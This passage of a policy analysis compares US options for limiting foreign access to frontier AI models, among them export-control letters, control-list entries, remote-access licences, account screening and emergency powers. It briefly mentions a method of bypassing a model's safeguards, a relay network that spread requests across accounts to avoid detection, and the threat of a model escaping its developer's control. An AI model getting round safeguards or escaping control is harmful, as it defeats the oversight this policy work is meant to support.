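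## What are the options, and how do they compare?

The US government has at least seven ways to handle foreign access to AI models, and it could combine several of them. The Commerce Department could adopt some on its own, while others need an act of Congress.

### Letters to single companies

The simplest option is to keep the current practice, in which the Commerce Department sends a developer an is-informed letter requiring a licence when it is worried about a model. Existing law supports this for exports of weights, but a letter that covers queries, like the June 2026 order to Anthropic, depends on the disputed idea that a query is an export. A more careful letter would name the ability that caused concern, apply only to particular customers or countries, and set an end date.

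Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off letters unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI. The strongest objection to such letters is that developers can't follow an unpublished standard. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet the order came three days after the release. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, describes the order as the mandatory advance approval that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier.

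### A control-list entry based on tested ability

BIS could put weights back on the control list based on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into training it. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq suggests starting with 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet classified. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521.

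The Defense and State Departments must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created the category. Exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case. An entry lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed a matching control to a group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. After that, the head of BIS must find that keeping the control is in the national interest.

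BIS has used the category for AI before. In January 2020 it listed software for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite and similar images. The United States proposed a shared control within the year, but the pandemic kept the Wassenaar group from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the entry twice, and its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gives 6 January 2023 as the date when the software would move to the residual class, EAR99, unless BIS renewed or reclassified it.

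If open-weight models are about six months behind, a three-year entry written for today's best model would spend most of its term controlling abilities that anyone could download. The entry should therefore lapse for any ability that a published model has matched in the same tests.

The entry might cover the unpublished weights of any model that builds a complete exploit for at least 10 of the 41 Chrome flaws that the British and American testing centres used in July. Forty-one tasks are too few. If a model's true success rate were 25 per cent and the tasks were independent, it would reach 10 successes only about 60 per cent of the time, so whether it needed a licence would depend partly on luck. Using several hundred tasks would reduce the problem. The entry would also have to specify the number of attempts and the computing budget.

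BIS can instead list an item by model number, so it could name Mythos 5. That would be quick and clear, but the developer's next model would be exempt until BIS named it too.

BIS would also have to choose whether to list weights as software or as technology, because the choice affects who needs a licence under the deemed-export rule. An Indian student working with private weights in a Boston laboratory could need a licence if BIS listed weights as technology, as it did in 2025, but not if it listed them as object code. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights would, in the long term, make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign staff they depend on.

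The strongest objection to controlling weights is that an adversary may not need them. Just Security points out that a user in a restricted country could try to get missile-guidance code or radar designs from a model's public interface.

### A licence for remote use

Congress could close that gap by requiring a licence before a provider lets certain foreigners use a named model. In a workable version, Commerce would publish the list of models and explain why each one is on it. The requirement would apply to users in arms-embargoed countries and to companies headquartered there, but not to people lawfully living in the United States.

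The Remote Access Security Act could probably supply the power, though its supporters were thinking of rented chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP also wants the law to treat remote access to a model as an export. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a narrower emergency power, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and Legion LegalTech cited the doctrine in its lawsuit over Fable 5.

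The strongest objection concerns who the licence requirement would cover. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes the problem for rented chips. If the rule covers only Chinese customers, providers have to identify those using shell companies and disguised internet addresses. If it covers all foreigners, providers lose a lot of revenue and the government angers its allies. The problem is harder for hosted models, which have far more customers than data centres do.

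### A ban on listed entities

A narrower rule would bar providers from serving organisations on a published list, or companies that those organisations mostly own. Providers would have to check the ownership of any account that spends more than, say, $10,000 a month, and keep the records for five years.

The customer checks in the November 2026 rule on rented chips are a useful template, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of those checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the Entity List restricts exports, so applying it to queries would need a new statute or Treasury sanctions. Section 744.6 of the EAR already covers help for some military-intelligence users.

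Tan proposes a similar approach for rented chips, with strict checks on listed companies and their affiliates, and audits of customers who exceed a set amount of computing power.

The strongest objection to lists is that they are always late. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. Someone who needs only an account with a model provider can replace a front company much faster.

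Ownership tests can also provoke retaliation. Tan notes that when the United States extended its controls in 2025 to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, Beijing imposed broad restrictions on rare earths, partly in response to US tariffs. The two governments then suspended those measures for a year.

### The screening problem

Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion users, 12,000 of whom are barred. It checks everyone with a system that catches 99 per cent of barred users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

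The system catches 11,880 barred users, but it also flags about 1.2 million people who have done nothing wrong:

0.001 × (1,200,000,000 − 12,000) = 1,199,988

Only about 1 per cent of the flagged users are barred, because barred users are rare. At ten minutes per case, staff would need about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people, to review them all.

Now suppose the provider checks only its million largest accounts, and half of the barred users are among them.

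| | Check everyone | Check the largest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1.2 billion | 1 million |
| Barred users among them | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Barred users caught | 11,880 | 5,940 |
| Other users flagged | 1,199,988 | 994 |
| Share of flagged users who are barred | 1% | 86% |
| Barred users missed | 120 | 6,060 |

The same staff member could now review every case in about seven months. But the provider misses half of the barred users, because it never checks them. The result also depends on how many barred users have large accounts. If only 600 of the 12,000 did, the check would catch 594 and wrongly flag 999 other users, so 37 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to barred users.

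Barred users would also adapt to a rule for large accounts. Moonshot's relay network spread its requests thinly across many accounts, so the rule would have missed it unless Anthropic had first linked those accounts. The rule should therefore combine the usage of accounts that share an owner, a payment method or a pattern of requests, much as BIS combines linked data centres.

A second check on flagged users would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 11,760 barred users and 1,200 others flagged, even if everyone were screened. But a barred user with good false documents might pass both checks, and an honest user with an unusual name might fail both.

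The 99 per cent figure is too high for a military laboratory, which can pay a real person to open a real company. If the check caught only half of the barred users with large accounts, it would find 3,000 of the 12,000. Account checks are worth having for bulk users, including distillers, but work poorly against a few careful people.

### Staged access

With staged access, a developer first offers a risky model to users it has vetted, such as power companies and security researchers, then opens it to others after a fixed period or once tests show its safeguards work. Just Security has published a proposal to restrict the riskiest models to vetted researchers, under independent oversight, while leaving other models widely available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar approach to releasing open weights.

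Under existing law, developers can choose to limit early access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but requiring them to do so would take a statute. A sensible rule would require published vetting criteria, allow foreign applicants and set a date when general access begins unless the government gives reasons for delay.

The strongest objection is that choosing the first users gives them an advantage over their competitors. When Commerce partly lifted its June order, the approved users were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Malaysian power company faces the same attackers but had to wait.

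### Security duties without licences

Congress could require developers to protect unreleased weights without requiring a licence to sell or host anything. The law would specify the kind of attack a developer must be able to stop, perhaps using RAND's fourth security level, which covers routine operations by leading state hacking groups. An outside tester would check the defences every year, and the developer would have to report any theft within 72 hours.

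The FRONTIER Act is the nearest federal proposal. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says large developers would have to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights, and the very largest would also have to hire government-licensed auditors. A Commerce official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Act could be stronger than California's law, which lets each developer choose its own level of security, but only if those requirements were demanding.

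The strongest objection is that these duties don't restrict a developer that chooses to sell its weights, or access to them.

### No new control

The government could also leave models unrestricted and help American companies sell them. It needs no new power to do this, and the president has already set up an export programme. BIS says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", though it said this when announcing the November restrictions. OpenAI has asked for an export strategy that spreads "democratic AI", according to CEPA.

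Supporters can point to how competitors reacted to the June order. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders, while the Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can't have prompted these companies to build their models, which takes months, but it gave them a good selling point. Just Security argues more broadly that controls can gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI.

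The strongest objection to "no new control" is that the policy may not survive its first emergency. Rasser points out that the administration went in ten days from a voluntary system to the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy. If Congress leaves Commerce's powers as they are and adds no rules for using them, Commerce could respond to an emergency with another letter.

### Four cases

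Suppose a Chinese military laboratory sets up a company in Singapore to use an American developer's hosted model to look for software flaws. An Indian student in Boston uses the same model for coursework, and a start-up in Malaysia builds an app on it through an API. Another American developer plans to publish the weights of a powerful model next week.

| Option | Military laboratory | Student | Start-up | Developer |
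|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to single companies | Loses access under an order like June's | Loses access too | Loses access too | Needs a licence if a letter requires one, but may sue |
| Entry for weights | Can still query the model | Can query it, but may need a licence to work with the weights | Can query it, but needs a licence to hold the weights | Can publish, unless BIS changes the rule on published material |
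| Licence for remote use | Barred, if the provider discovers the owner | No licence, if the law exempts US residents | No licence, if the law covers only arms-embargoed countries | No effect |
| Ban on listed entities | Barred, if the laboratory is listed and the provider discovers the link | No effect | Ownership check if it spends enough | No effect |
| Staged access | Waits, unless it passes the vetting | Waits, unless the university is vetted | Waits, unless it is vetted | Tests with vetted users first, if it agrees or a law requires it |
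| Security duties | Finds it harder to steal weights, but can still query | No effect | No effect | Protects the weights until publication |
| No new control | Can query, unless the provider catches it | No effect | May get help from the export programme | Can publish |

Only the June order would have cut off the Singapore company without anyone having to discover who owned it. But it would also have cut off the student and the start-up, and the laboratory could have got around it by setting up a company in Delaware. The narrower options spare ordinary users but depend on the provider investigating its customers.

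A ban on listed entities combines well with security duties. The ban would give a provider a clear legal reason to close the laboratory's account once the provider knew who was behind it, and better security would make the weights harder to steal. Neither measure would affect the student much, and the start-up would face at most an ownership check.

The November 2026 rule already affects the start-up. If it wanted to run an open-weight model on its own advanced chips, its supplier would need a licence, while an American cloud company nearby could use the exclusion that Morrison Foerster describes. To promote exports, a government might start by making those licences easy for small Malaysian companies to get.

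None of the options deals well with a developer who is about to publish model weights. A review before release could help if it included the kind of First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends. But the government's existing review excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

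### Notice, reasons and time limits

Anyone who receives an export-control order has few ways to challenge it. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts decisions under ECRA from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Companies also have no formal right to appeal BIS's decision to put their product in the 0Y521 category, according to Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*.

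Congress first wrote the exemption in 1949, when it thought export controls would be temporary. In 1991 ACUS, a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions, recommended repealing it. ACUS argued that courts could review many legal and factual questions without interfering in foreign policy, and that a single appeals court should hear the cases so it could build expertise.

Its other recommendations would also suit orders about AI models. Commerce would explain a refusal in enough detail for the company to contest it. If the evidence were classified, the company's lawyers might see it under a court-style protective order. In an emergency, Commerce could still act first, but the company would get a prompt hearing afterwards, and the order would go no further than the threat required. The June order would probably not have met that last requirement, because it covered Canadian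 lawyers' software as well as Chinese intelligence.

Three recent proposals would create new emergency powers over models. They would apply to American users as well as foreign ones.

| Proposal | What would justify an order | Who acts | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | A credible, acute threat | A new review agency | 72 hours for a first review, 30 days for a written decision |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | About 45 days for a provisional order, up to 90 for a final one, renewable |
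| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent threat of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | 72 hours for an evaluator to report such a threat |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from a PolicyRisk summary, and the figures for Anthropic's draft come from *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Anthropic's draft covers only threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

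Time limits alone would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice that long, and Rasser's deadline is 30 days. Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the shutdown, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a method for finding software flaws threatened imminent mass harm. But the same requirement could delay action against a real danger while the evidence is still incomplete.

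Rasser's most useful suggestion is to match the response to the severity of the problem. A narrow method of bypassing a model's safeguards might require only a patch and closer monitoring. A more serious problem could lead to restricted access or better record-keeping, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. In June, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block the method in question and watch for attempts to use it while outside testers checked Amazon's claim.

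Rasser would also let an order lapse if the government missed a deadline. This would protect companies from indefinite restrictions, but it could put a dangerous model back online because the testers were short of staff. CAISI, which Rasser wants to build the agency around, has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Without that money, short deadlines would lead to rushed findings or to orders that expired before anyone had tested the model.

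### Working with allies

A control that only the United States applies sends barred customers to providers elsewhere. Chatham House warns that people tend to get round controls through the gaps between national systems, so allies would need shared rules. But the June order made such rules harder to agree on by treating allied users as part of the risk. A British bank that loses access has the same problem whatever the motive for the order, though Christakis may be right to argue in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't see it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them.

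Rasser proposes that allies begin by accepting each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only later align their export controls. This order makes sense because the first step benefits everyone. If Britain accepted an American test of a model, the developer could avoid repeating it, and Britain would learn more about a system its companies already use. An existing network of ten governments' testing bodies could do the early work, though many lack the computing power and security-cleared staff to test the most advanced models themselves.

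The United States could also give allies an exception from the start. This matters especially for a temporary 0Y521 entry, which by default requires a licence for every country except Canada. Without an exception, an entry for weights would stop an American developer from copying its own model to a data centre in London until BIS approved a licence.
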